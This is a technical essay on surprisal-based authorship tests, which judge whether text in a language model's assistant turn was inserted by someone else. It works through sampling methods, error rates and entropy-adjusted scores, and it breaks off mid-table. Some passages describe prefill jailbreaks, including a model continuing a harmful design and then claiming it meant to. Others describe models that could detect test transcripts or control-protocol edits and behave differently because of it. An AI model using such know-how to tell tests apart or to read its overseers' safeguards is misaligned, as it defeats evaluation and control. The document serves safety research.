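# When a language model's own unlikely tokens look like someone else's: false positives in surprisal-based authorship tests

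## Why a model might judge authorship by how unlikely a text is

A surprisal-based authorship test tries to determine whether a language model wrote a text by measuring how improbable the text is under the model's own probabilities. The text is in the assistant turn of a chatbot conversation, the part labelled as the model's own words. The model usually did write it, but whoever runs the software can insert other text there, and the model receives that text in the same form as its own output. A test that flags improbable text will catch some of these insertions. It will also produce false positives, rejecting some text the model did write, because a model chooses words partly at random and sometimes chooses improbable ones.

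### How a model writes, and how to measure surprise

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate procedure, the sampler, draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. Samplers have settings that make unlikely tokens more or less common, chiefly temperature (which flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw) and nucleus sampling (which discards the least likely tokens). Unless the settings force the most likely token every time, the same prompt can lead to different replies.

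The surprisal of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

s = −ln p

The unit is the nat. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and every tenfold drop in probability adds about 2.3 nats, so a one-in-a-thousand token comes to 6.9. Entropy is the corresponding figure for a whole position in the text, before anyone knows which token will appear there. It is the average surprisal over all the candidates, each weighted by its own probability:

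H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a reply so far reads "You're absolutely" and, to keep the sums short, only four tokens can follow. The probabilities here are invented.

| Next token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| correct | 0.07 | 2.66 | 0.19 |
| brilliant | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.08 |
| wrong | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to an entropy of about 0.41 nats, which is low because the model is nearly certain of the next word. If the sampler drew from this distribution repeatedly, the surprisals of the drawn tokens would average about 0.41. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, state the general rule that when a model generates its own text, the expected surprisal of a token equals the entropy of the distribution it came from. However, no single draw from the table has a surprisal of 0.41, and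 one draw in a hundred has a surprisal more than ten times that average.

To score a longer passage, one adds up or averages the surprisals of its tokens. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the mean surprisal, which ranks texts in the same order as the mean.

### Prefills, and why it matters whether a model can spot one

A prefill is text that someone other than the model has placed in the assistant turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, uses the word more narrowly, for a final assistant message that a developer supplies for Claude to continue. Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept this kind of prefill, while newer ones return an error. Developers may still write earlier assistant messages by hand, since according to Anthropic these "don't have to come from Claude". Prefills in the wider sense, which is the one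 that matters for authorship, therefore remain possible on current models.

People insert such text for different reasons, one of which is to attack the model. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes prefilling as "putting words in its mouth" and notes that it is a common way to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. In an example from Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, a user asked for a system to intercept and delay time-sensitive political emails, and the attacker supplied the opening of a compliant reply. The open-weight model Qwen3-14B continued from that opening with a design. When asked afterwards whether it had meant to say that, it answered that it had. A model that could detect that it had not written the opening would have a reason to stop, and G.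 and Lindsey therefore suggest that sensitivity to prefills could serve as a defence.

Safety researchers also insert text, and a model's ability to notice it can undermine their tests. In a misalignment-continuation test, the tester writes a transcript in which the assistant has already begun a harmful action, then checks whether the model continues it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, point out that a model which recognises the earlier turns as foreign may behave well for that reason alone. The developer then cannot rule out that the model would continue a harmful action it believed was its own. The problem also affects control protocols, in which a developer edits or replaces the output of a model it does not trust. A model that notices the edits learns something about how the developer is guarding against it. Wang and colleagues tested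 three kinds of insertion: a stretch of reasoning cut off mid-sentence, the first 25 or so words of an answer, and a complete earlier turn.

The opposite error can also be harmful. A model that wrongly concludes someone else wrote its earlier work may abandon a sound answer. If it makes the same mistake about its own misconduct, a tester may wrongly blame tampering.

### What the transcript leaves out

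A language model ordinarily has no memory of having written a text. Anthropic describes its interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation again with every request. The model receives a string of tokens with labels marking whose turn is whose. A program can run the model over that string and recompute the probability of each token, but it cannot recover whether the model sampled a token or a person typed it, because the string would be the same in either case.

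This also holds within a single reply. In the blog post *How might LLMs detect injected tokens?*, Grace Kind notes that a model's internal states at earlier positions feed into later ones, but that the network receives no information from the sampling step. A model might compare a token with a stored plan of what it had been about to produce, which is a separate kind of evidence, but it would still be inferring where the token came from. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' self-knowledge, describes self-recognition as "amnesic authorship attribution", which relies on statistical regularities in the text rather than recall.

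Anthropic's newer models are a partial exception, because Anthropic ties each block of their hidden reasoning to the exact conversation that came before it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that if a developer alters an earlier message and sends the old block back, the block fails a check, and the platform either returns an error or drops it. This is a record of provenance, but the platform keeps it outside the text the model reads and uses it to decide which reasoning the model can reuse. A developer can still add a turn from another company's model at the end of the conversation without invalidating any earlier block.

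### The surprisal cue

When a model has no record of what it wrote, a natural cue to authorship is how likely it would have been to write the text. The simplest test treats text the model was very unlikely to write as probably not its own. It computes the passage's surprisal and answers "not mine" if the value is above a chosen threshold.

Lindsey argues that telling a model's own replies from planted ones "must involve estimating the likelihood" that it would have produced the token in that context. He thinks this holds whether the model works out the likelihood afresh from the text or refers back to an intention it had already formed. In one of his experiments, Claude models read a sentence and had to say the word that came to mind, but the experimenter forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". When asked on the next turn whether they had meant to say it, the models typically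 answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) tested how well the cue works when a program applies it directly. They had four small open models summarise BBC news articles in a sentence or two, then used each model's perplexity to separate its own summaries from the human-written ones, on a set of 8,192 articles. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen human summary gets a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen summary by the model (50% is guessing). When the model was given the original prompt, AUROC ranged from 97% to 99.7%. Without the prompt it fell to between 32% and 52%, no better than guessing. Ministral-3-8B did much worse than guessing because it usually gave the human summaries lower perplexity than its own, perhaps because they were in its training data. The cue can therefore be very strong, but only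 if the scorer has the context in which the text was produced. AUROC also measures only how well perplexity ranks whole passages by two quite different authors. It doesn't measure how many genuine texts a particular threshold would reject, or how well the cue works on a single odd word.

A model's verdict on authorship may not match its probabilities. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various short texts. It nearly always disclaimed famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, although it assigned them low surprisal and would have claimed them if that were its only criterion. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced the word "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", wherever it appeared in a model's answer as the answer was being generated. In all 19 models, the mean surprisal of the next eight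 tokens rose above that of an untouched answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. A program could read this rise from the probabilities, but fewer than one reply in a thousand stated that a word had been switched. Results from a program that reads a model's probabilities therefore do not carry over to the model's own answers about authorship, or the reverse.

### One wrong word

In Kind's example, the cue is a single unlikely word. Claude is about to write "You're absolutely right about that!" when someone inserts "wrong" in place of "right", and Claude continues, "You're absolutely wrong to question yourself! You're on the right track."

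Once "wrong" is in the text, the model takes it into account when computing every later probability, so the words it goes on to choose fit. Most of the evidence of the insertion is therefore in one token. In the table's invented figures, that token has a surprisal of 4.6 nats at a position where the entropy is 0.41. A program that checks tokens one at a time would notice it, but it would largely disappear in an average over a long reply. Kind considers longer insertions easier to detect because they can also differ in style from the surrounding text, as a run of misspelt abuse would. In a follow-up post, she adds that a mismatch can involve more than one position. The word "wrong" also fits poorly with the "absolutely" before it, and each further foreign token can add to the conflict.

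Kind also notes that when the model's distribution is close to uniform, an inserted token may fit it well despite being different from the one the sampler drew. If a hundred first names for a character are equally likely at some position, each has probability 0.01 and a surprisal of 4.6 nats, the same as "wrong" in the table. But the entropy is also 4.6 nats, so each name is exactly as surprising as the average draw. If someone swapped one name for another, the change could not be detected from the probabilities at that position. A fixed threshold below 4.6 nats would instead reject every name the model could have chosen.

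The cue can also mislead when the distribution is sharply peaked, where it ought to work best. If "wrong" has a one-in-a-hundred chance of following "You're absolutely", about ten of every thousand untouched replies that reach that point will continue with it. Any of those ten may go on "to question yourself!", and the transcript and its surprisal will then be identical to those of Kind's tampered one. A test that reads only the transcript must give both the same verdict, and a threshold low enough to catch the insertion also misclassifies all ten of the model's own replies.

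A better scorer would not help when two different histories produce the same transcript. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) proves a similar bound for a related problem, measuring how much of an AI-assisted document is a person's own contribution, and the argument carries over. If 1 means "the model wrote it" and 0 means "someone inserted it", any single score between 0 and 1 is off by at least one half for one of the histories, and choosing the score at random does not help. The paper does not conclude that detection is impossible. A test can do well on average where the two sources usually produce different text. But it does so by learning which history is typical for a given transcript, and an improbable token that the model really drew is by definition not typical.

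### Counting the errors

The test has two possible verdicts and the text has two possible origins, so there are four possible outcomes. Below, "positive" always means the verdict "not mine", because the test is looking for text the model didn't write.

| | Verdict: "mine" | Verdict: "not mine" |
|---|---|---|
| **The model wrote the text** | True negative: the model's text, rightly claimed | **False positive: the model's text, wrongly disowned** |
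| **Someone else inserted the text** | False negative: an insertion missed | True positive: an insertion caught |

The false positive rate, calculated from the top row, is the share of the model's genuine outputs that the test labels "not mine." It differs from the share of "not mine" verdicts that are mistaken, which depends on how many insertions there are.

The literature has no settled convention for reporting these errors. Wang and colleagues had models answer "me" or "not me" and, like the table, count flagging an untampered text as a false positive. Nguyen and colleagues instead report a "claim rate", the share of replies that a model says it intended. Across ten models, the claim rate on prefilled replies averaged 25.3%, counting only prompts where the prefill changed whether the model refused. This is a false negative rate in the table's terms. The false positive rate is 100% minus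 the claim rate on *untouched* replies, and the rates at which G.'s model answered "Me" about its own text convert in the same way.

Overall accuracy can hide this error. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked each of ten models whether it had written texts drawn from all ten. A model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time but wrong about every text it wrote. The paper treats "yes, I wrote it" as the positive answer, so it would count these errors as false negatives. In this report, where "someone else wrote it" is the positive answer, they are false positives, at a rate of 100%.

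## How ordinary sampling produces unlikely tokens, and what a fixed threshold does with them

In the invented example above, ten untouched replies in a thousand continue "You're absolutely" with "wrong" if the sampler draws straight from the model's distribution. Most samplers can reshape that distribution first. In the formulas below, p(v) is the probability the model gives token v, and p′(v) is the probability that the sampler draws it. Surprisal always comes from p, so a token that the sampler has made more common still counts as improbable. This is one source of error for a scorer without access to the sampler's settings.

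### Temperature

The network's direct output is a raw score u(v) for every token in its vocabulary. Sampling software turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each by the temperature T, exponentiating, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

p′(v) = exp(u(v)/T) / Σ exp(u(w)/T)

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution, p. The effect of any other temperature is easiest to see by comparing two tokens, because it raises the odds between them to the power 1/T:

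p′(a)/p′(b) = (p(a)/p(b))^(1/T)

If a token has probability 0.001 and the top token has 0.9, the odds of sampling the unlikely token rather than the top one are 1 to 900 at temperature 1. At temperature 1.5, the odds are about 1 to 93, nearly ten times as high. At 0.5, they are 1 to 810,000.

A high temperature raises the probability of thousands of unlikely tokens at once, so the change in any one of them understates the change in the tail as a whole. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model completes a sentence about a rainbow resulting from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At temperature 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3% and "water" 0.1%. At temperature 3, "light" falls to 34.4% and "water" rises to 3.4%. The six tokens listed in the paper hold about 99.9% of the probability at temperature 1 but only 54% at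 temperature 3, so the rest of the vocabulary goes from about one draw in a thousand to nearly one in two.

Text sampled this way soon stops making sense. With no other safeguard, the small open model Mistral 7B solved 29.6% of a set of school maths problems at temperature 0.7, 17.5% at temperature 1, and none at 1.5.

### Cutting off the tail

Even at temperature 1 the tail causes problems. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, and got largely incoherent text. A news story about stranded whales, for instance, included "a major white-bat and umidauda migration" across Australia. They blame an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each with a low probability, that together come up too often. Their remedy, like the others in common use, is truncation. The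 sampler keeps a set K of candidates, drops the rest, and rescales what remains:

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(w), summing over the tokens w in K

The methods differ in how they choose K. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues point out that no single k suits every position. A small k removes good candidates when hundreds of nouns would fit, while a large k keeps bad ones when only one word fits, and rescaling makes those bad candidates slightly more likely.

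"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" introduced nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level, such as 0.9. The number of tokens kept therefore varies. This method removes many tokens when the model puts most of its probability on a few, but it sets no minimum probability for any one token. Suppose 1,000 tokens each have probability 0.001. At a level of 0.9, the sampler keeps 900 of them, and every token it can draw has a probability of 0.001 under the model. A test that rejects any token with a probability below 0.002 would always conclude that the model didn't write the text, even though the sampler worked as intended.

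Min-p sampling, the method Nguyen, Baker and colleagues propose, does have a floor, but a relative one. A developer picks a base b, and the sampler keeps every token whose probability is at least b times that of the top token:

K = {v : p(v) ≥ b × p(top)}

The min-p paper recommends a base b between 0.05 and 0.1. If the top token has a probability of 0.9 and b is 0.1, the floor is 0.09, so a token with probability 0.001 can't be sampled. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.001, but the floor is 0.0001 and all of them survive. Min-p therefore limits how far a sampled token's surprisal can exceed the top token's (2.3 nats at b = 0.1), but it sets no fixed limit on the surprisal itself.

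Samplers usually combine these rules with a temperature, and the order affects which tokens are kept. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues compute the min-p floor after applying the temperature, so the condition on the model's original probabilities becomes p(v) ≥ b^T × p(top). At temperature 3, a base of 0.1 keeps tokens up to a thousand times less likely than the top one. In the rainbow example, "water" falls just below this limit and is excluded, whereas nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps it and draws it 3.8% of the time.

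The table applies each method to the four invented candidates that could follow "You're absolutely".

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, 0.95 | Min-p, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.90 | 0.763 | 0.993 | 0.909 | 0.928 | 1 |
| correct | 0.07 | 0.139 | 0.006 | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0 |
| brilliant | 0.02 | 0.060 | 0.0005 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
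| wrong | 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 1.5, "wrong" appears in about one reply in 26 instead of one in 100. At 0.5, it appears in about one in 8,000, and the three truncation methods, at these settings, rule it out. Anyone who knew that the sampler used one of these methods could conclude from the word alone that someone had interfered.

*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines epsilon sampling as keeping only tokens whose probability exceeds a fixed floor. It is the only sampler here that suits a fixed threshold. If the model writes at temperature 1 with a floor of 0.001, and the scorer recovers the same probabilities, a test that rejects tokens below 0.001 never rejects the model's own text. Under every other method in the table, except top-k with a low enough k in a very peaked distribution, whether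 one of the model's own tokens can fall below the threshold depends on how uncertain the model was at that position.

### How uncertain models are about their own text

Chat models usually put nearly all the probability on one token. G. and Lindsey measured the entropy at each position in chat outputs from Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The median was 0.02 nats, and nearly every position was below 1 nat. On ordinary web text without chat formatting, the median was 1.74 nats.

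With a median entropy of 0.02 nats, the top token has a probability of at least 0.98 at half the positions or more. This is because entropy is the average surprisal and the top token has the lowest surprisal, so −ln p(top) can't be larger than the entropy. At those positions, nucleus sampling at 0.95 would keep only the top token. At an entropy of 1.74 nats, the lower bound on the top token's probability is only 0.18.

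Entropy also limits how often an untruncated sampler can draw a very unlikely token. Because surprisals are never negative and average to the entropy H, the chance of drawing a token with surprisal s or more is at most H/s. For a one-in-a-thousand token (6.9 nats), this limit is 0.3% at a position with an entropy of 0.02 nats and 25% at a position with 1.74. The real rates may be far lower, but because the limit is so low where entropy is low, unlikely tokens in a chat reply mostly come from the minority of positions where several continuations are open. *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a small Qwen model working on maths. Most of the tokens it drew had a high probability, and the median probability fell steadily as entropy rose.

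This certainty comes largely from post-training, the stage when developers turn a general text predictor (the "base model") into an assistant. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct replies written by itself and by four other chat models, and its entropy was clearly lowest on its own replies. The corresponding base model showed no such gap. When they repeated the comparison across model sizes, the gap was close to zero at around 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. A surprisal test therefore has the strongest signal when a large post-trained model is answering in its usual role.

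Without that advantage, a threshold may barely separate human text from a model's. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles. On average, 6.7% of the human writers' tokens had a probability below 0.0009. Tokens above that floor held 94% of the models' probability, so if the models had sampled the next token at the same positions without truncation, about 6% of their tokens would also have fallen below it. If we treat the positions as independent, about 97% of 50-token human passages and 95% of the models' would contain at least one such token, so a test that rejected passages for containing one would be nearly useless.

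Pretraining teaches a model to match the statistics of human text. To the extent that it succeeds, the tokens it samples are unlikely as often as the words a human writes. Ardoin and colleagues obtained excellent separation with perplexity because their chat models assigned much lower perplexity to their own summaries than to a journalist's. Not every language model's probabilities would separate them as well.

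### How often models draw unlikely tokens

The best recent counts of unlikely tokens come from reinforcement learning, where researchers have a practical reason to care about them. In the usual set-up for reasoning tasks, a model writes several answers to a maths problem and a program checks each final answer. Training then gives every token in a correct answer the same reward, including any odd ones, which makes all of them more likely.

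Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, looked for such tokens in answers that small open models had sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation. They flagged a token when its probability was below 0.01 × exp(−H), where H is the entropy at that position. A flagged token's surprisal is therefore at least 4.6 nats above the average for a draw at that position. In the answers that earned a reward, a mean of about 1.9% of tokens were flagged, while the median was 0.2%. This gap suggests that a minority of the measurements had a great many flagged tokens.

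Their cut-off is never above 0.01, and during training it averaged between 0.007 and 0.0095. The share of tokens below a fixed threshold of 0.01 must therefore be at least as large as the share they report. The figures are probably high for everyday use, because the models tested were not finished chat products with a truncating sampler. Even so, a threshold of 0.01 would very often flag the model's own tokens in some ordinary settings.

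Some of the flagged passages look like tampering. In one solution to a geometry problem, where nobody had inserted any text, Qwen3-4B-Base began to restate the question and broke off into mangled formulas, some Korean and the word "Daisy". It then produced "You're absolutely right", stated the problem again, and reached the correct answer.

Other unlikely tokens are unremarkable. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) lists the most frequent low-probability tokens in reasoning text, and many are interchangeable, such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just". When a model could open a sentence in a dozen ways, it gives none of them a high probability. Other tokens on the list, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood", express doubt. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, add "wait", "however" and "perhaps", and want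 to protect these words because they often begin a new line of reasoning. They contrast them with words that are irrelevant to the argument, such as "cost" and "fine". Standard training made the useful words less likely to appear as low-probability draws, while a training bonus for randomness produced more of the irrelevant ones. The rate of unlikely tokens can therefore change from one version of a model to the next, so a threshold tuned on one version may not suit its successor.

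Rejecting every token that wasn't the model's top prediction would be even worse. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) ranked the tokens a model had sampled by probability and found that almost all of the lowest tenth were not the top prediction. This rule would therefore reject nearly a tenth of the model's own tokens, and possibly more.

*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives a different explanation for the most extreme draws in a small reasoning model. During training, a meaningless token, such as a Tibetan character in the middle of a puzzle, occasionally interrupted the model's reasoning, which then continued normally. The developers flagged a response if it contained a rare vocabulary item whose log-probability was at least 2 nats below that of a uniform choice over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that means a probability of at most about 1.4 in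 a million. In the worst checkpoint (a saved version of the model from partway through training), 19.9% of responses were flagged.

Drawing a one-in-a-million token is unsurprising when enough tokens are that unlikely. At the interrupted positions, entropy had spiked. The top three candidates typically held about 70% of the probability, and much of the rest was spread over a huge number of tokens. Each of these was very unlikely, but their combined probability was substantial. Excluding tokens with less than one hundred-thousandth of the top token's probability (a min-p floor) cut the share of flagged responses to 0.1%.

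### The false-positive rate grows with length

The simplest way to use a threshold is to disown the whole turn if any token in it has a probability below some value τ. Let q be the chance that a genuine token falls below τ. This is the total probability of all the tokens below the threshold, so it can be much larger than τ. If 50,000 tokens each have a probability of one in a million, a threshold of two in a million gives a q of 5%.

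A genuine token passes with probability 1 − q. If q is the same at every position, and the positions are independent, all N tokens of a turn pass with probability (1 − q)^N. The test disowns the turn in every other case, so its false-positive rate is

1 − (1 − q)^N

| Chance per token (q) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
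| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A test that is wrong about one token in a thousand is tolerable on a short paragraph, but on a 1,000-token answer it rejects the model's own work more often than not. Long turns are common for reasoning models, and Lou and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer when they tested theirs. If their median rate of 0.2% applied throughout, the rule would reject 18% of genuine 100-token turns and 86% of genuine 1,000-token turns.

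Solving the formula for q gives about f/N when the target false-positive rate f is small. A 1% rate on a 10,000-token turn therefore requires a q of about one in a million.

In real text, q varies with position because the next token is sometimes almost determined and sometimes one of many plausible options. One unlikely draw can also make another more likely. G. and Lindsey tested this effect by appending different tokens to the same text and measuring the entropy at the next position. That entropy rose approximately linearly with the amount by which the appended token's surprisal exceeded the entropy at its own position. Over longer stretches of text from the Llama base model, entropy stayed roughly level at temperature 1, drifted down at lower temperatures, and rose at high ones. Unlikely tokens should therefore tend to cluster, as they did in the geometry solution.

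Clustering partly helps the test, because ten unlikely tokens in one turn cause only one false positive instead of the ten they would cause if spread over ten turns. Regardless of clustering, the false-positive rate can't exceed the average number of flagged tokens per genuine turn.

Differences between tasks have a similar effect on the overall rate, but they also concentrate the errors in some tasks. Suppose half of a model's turns are routine ones with a q of zero, and the other half are stories with a q of 1 in 500, so the average is still 1 in 1,000. For turns of 1,000 tokens, the formula with the average q predicts that the test will reject 63% as not the model's own. It actually rejects 43%, because it rejects none of the routine turns and 86% of the stories. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would not see that the test was useless for fiction.

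### What a stricter threshold misses

A developer can lower τ until q is small enough, but how low it has to go depends on the shape of the tail. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the tokens below τ can have a combined probability of at most 100,000 × τ. Guaranteeing a q of one in a million at every position, regardless of the distribution, would therefore take a threshold of 10⁻¹¹, or about 25 nats. In practice a developer would measure q on a large sample of genuine text and choose a less extreme threshold. But measuring a one-in-a-million event takes many millions of tokens, and ZAYA1-8B's bad checkpoint shows that many strange draws can fall below a threshold that looks safe.

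A threshold that strict catches little except gibberish. In the invented figures, the "wrong" in Kind's example has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, well below any threshold that keeps false positives rare in long turns. Nearly every word of a well-written insertion would fall below it too. Suppose someone inserts 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.05 under the model. Each has a surprisal of 3 nats, which is unremarkable for a single draw, but together they come to 90 nats. The model's own text at those positions might have averaged 0.2 nats per token, or 6 in all. The model would be very unlikely to write a passage with such a high total, but the rule tests only the token with the highest surprisal.

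The problem is greatest when the inserted text comes from a close relative of the model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. At the positions where the two models' next-token predictions differed most, it measured the base model's probability for the trained version's most likely token. That probability was below 0.01 for only about 5% of these tokens with one training recipe, and for almost none with another. If someone inserted these tokens into the base model's turn, a threshold of 0.01 would miss about 19 in 20 of them, even though they come from the positions where the models differ most. On Lou and colleagues' figures, the same threshold would flag at least 1.9% of a model's own tokens on average.

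Adjusting the threshold only trades one error for the other. Raising it catches more insertions but also rejects more of the model's own text, especially when the text is long. Distinguishing "wrong" from an equally improbable first name requires a score that accounts for entropy.

### A limit on average surprisal

Another simple rule classifies a turn as someone else's if its mean surprisal is above some limit. This avoids the problem with length. For text sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, the mean surprisal of a long turn is close to the mean entropy of its positions, because high and low surprisals average out. In the four-token example, the entropy is 0.41 nats and the standard deviation of a single draw is about 0.93. Over 100 independent positions like that one, the standard deviation of the mean is only 0.09. A limit of 1 nat would then be more than six standard deviations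 above the expected mean, so false positives would be extremely rare, and even rarer in longer turns.

As a text gets longer, its mean surprisal approaches a value that depends on the task. If the task's average entropy is above the limit, more text makes a false positive more likely. In a list of names drawn from 100 equally likely ones, each name has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, so the list would fail a 1-nat limit at any length.

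Open-ended writing has more positions where several next tokens are plausible than factual writing does. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues also give the opening of a fantasy scene, in which a woman's blade flashes in the moonlight, followed by "The battle that ensued". At temperature 1 the model might continue with "was" (70.3%), "lasted" (9.5%), "between" (6.2%) or several others. The tokens they list contribute 0.92 nats of entropy at that position, compared with 0.09 in the rainbow sentence. One pair of sentences can't establish typical values for fiction and fact, but a tenfold difference is hard to accommodate with a single limit. If the limit is strict enough to be useful for factual answers, it may reject the model's own stories. Loosening it to accept those stories lets a lot of foreign text into factual answers.

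Holtzman and colleagues' measurements show that an average can fail badly. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from GPT-2 Large with each of several samplers, then calculated each set's perplexity under GPT-2 Large itself. The right-hand column gives their figures converted to nats.

| Text | Perplexity | Mean surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, always the top token | 1.50 | 0.41 |
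| GPT-2, top-k with k = 40 | 6.88 | 1.93 |
| GPT-2, temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 2.33 |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 2.52 |
| GPT-2, nucleus at 0.95 | 13.13 | 2.57 |
| GPT-2, full distribution | 22.73 | 3.12 |

A limit low enough to reject the average human passage would also reject the average passage that GPT-2 wrote with nucleus sampling or from its full distribution. If the limit were raised gradually, the test would accept the average human passage as the model's own before it accepted GPT-2's. Sampling from the same model with a small k or a lower temperature reverses the order, and the test begins to work.

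GPT-2 is an old base model, and current chat models are far more certain of what they write. For them, average surprisal is a much better guide, as the perplexity results of Ardoin and colleagues suggest. Its remaining weakness is inserted text that happens to be predictable, such as the Declaration of Independence. Repetition also lowers the average. Holtzman and colleagues found that the model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. An inserted passage that repeats itself can therefore become more likely to pass the test as it goes on.

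A single inserted word barely registers: one with a surprisal of 4.6 nats raises the mean of a 1,000-token reply by less than 0.005.

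## Scores that allow for the model's own uncertainty

In the invented figures, "wrong" after "You're absolutely" and each of a hundred equally likely first names have the same surprisal, 4.6 nats, but the other tokens that could have appeared differ. A fairer score compares a token's surprisal with the surprisals of the tokens the sampler might have drawn instead. The formulas below assume that the sampler draws directly from the model's distribution p, or that the scorer applies the same temperature and truncation as the sampler before computing anything.

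### Subtracting the entropy

Excess surprisal is a token's surprisal minus the entropy at its position:

e = s − H

The excess surprisal of "wrong" is 4.6 − 0.4, or 4.2 nats. For each name, it is zero, because the surprisal and the entropy are both 4.6. A test with a limit of 3 nats on excess surprisal would reject "wrong" and accept every name, which no test that limits surprisal alone can do.

A distribution's entropy is the average surprisal of tokens drawn from it, so excess surprisal (surprisal minus entropy) averages zero when the model samples from the distribution being scored. This holds at every position, whatever text came before, so the average is the same in arithmetic as in fiction.

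But an average of zero doesn't rule out frequent large values. Suppose three tokens share 70% of the probability equally and 30,000 others share the remaining 30% equally, much like the positions where stray characters interrupted ZAYA1-8B's reasoning. Each of the 30,000 has a probability of one in 100,000 and a surprisal of 11.5 nats. The entropy is 4.5 nats, so their surprisal exceeds it by 7.0 nats, even though the sampler draws one of these tokens three times in ten.

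Large excess surprisal does occur in practice. Lou and colleagues used a rule that was in effect a limit on excess surprisal, and it flagged an average of 1.9% of the models' own tokens.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Excess surprisal ignores how much surprisal normally varies at a position. The standard deviation of surprisal, σ, measures this, and dividing by it gives the standardised score, z:

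σ² = Σ p (ln p)² − H²

z = (s − H)/σ

At the long-tailed position above, σ is 4.6 nats, so a stray token scores only 1.5. When every possible token is equally likely, σ is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A program has to treat that case separately, as no evidence either way.

It is tempting to interpret z as if it followed a normal distribution, in which a value of 3 or more turns up about once in 740 draws. Token surprisals can be far more lopsided than that. Take a position with a 0.999 favourite and a single alternative at 0.001. The entropy is 0.008 nats and σ is 0.218, while the alternative has a surprisal of 6.908. Its standardised score is therefore

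(6.908 − 0.008)/0.218 ≈ 31.6

Under a normal distribution, a value that high would have a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁹, but the sampler draws the alternative once in a thousand such positions.

When only two tokens are possible, the less likely one, with probability p, scores √((1 − p)/p), which is above 3 whenever p is below 0.1. Chat models assign a probability close to 1 to most tokens they write, so a limit of three standard deviations would flag many of the less likely tokens they normally produce.

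The general guarantee for the standardised score is weak. Cantelli's inequality limits the chance of a score of k or more to 1/(1 + k²). When k is 31.6, this bound is one in a thousand, exactly the rate in the example, so no tighter bound can hold for every distribution. To guarantee a false-positive rate of one in a million per token, a tester would have to set the threshold at 1,000 standard deviations.

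### Tail mass

Tail mass avoids the detour through averages and spreads. It is the total probability of all tokens no more likely than the one that appeared:

t(x) = Σ p(v), summing over the tokens v with p(v) ≤ p(x)

It is the chance that the sampler would draw a token at least as unlikely as x. Statisticians call this a p-value.

When the model samples a token, the chance that the token's tail mass is at most α is itself at most α. Tail mass increases with a token's probability, so the tokens with a tail mass of α or less are the least likely ones. The most likely of these has a tail mass equal to the sum of all their probabilities, which is the chance of drawing one of them. Since that tail mass is at most α, so is the chance.

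In the four-token example, "brilliant" has a tail mass of 0.03 and "wrong" has 0.01. A test at α = 0.05 rejects both, so its false-positive rate is 3%. The table compares the scores for the cases so far, with surprisals in nats.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Excess surprisal | Standardised score | Tail mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wrong" after "You're absolutely" | 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.01 |
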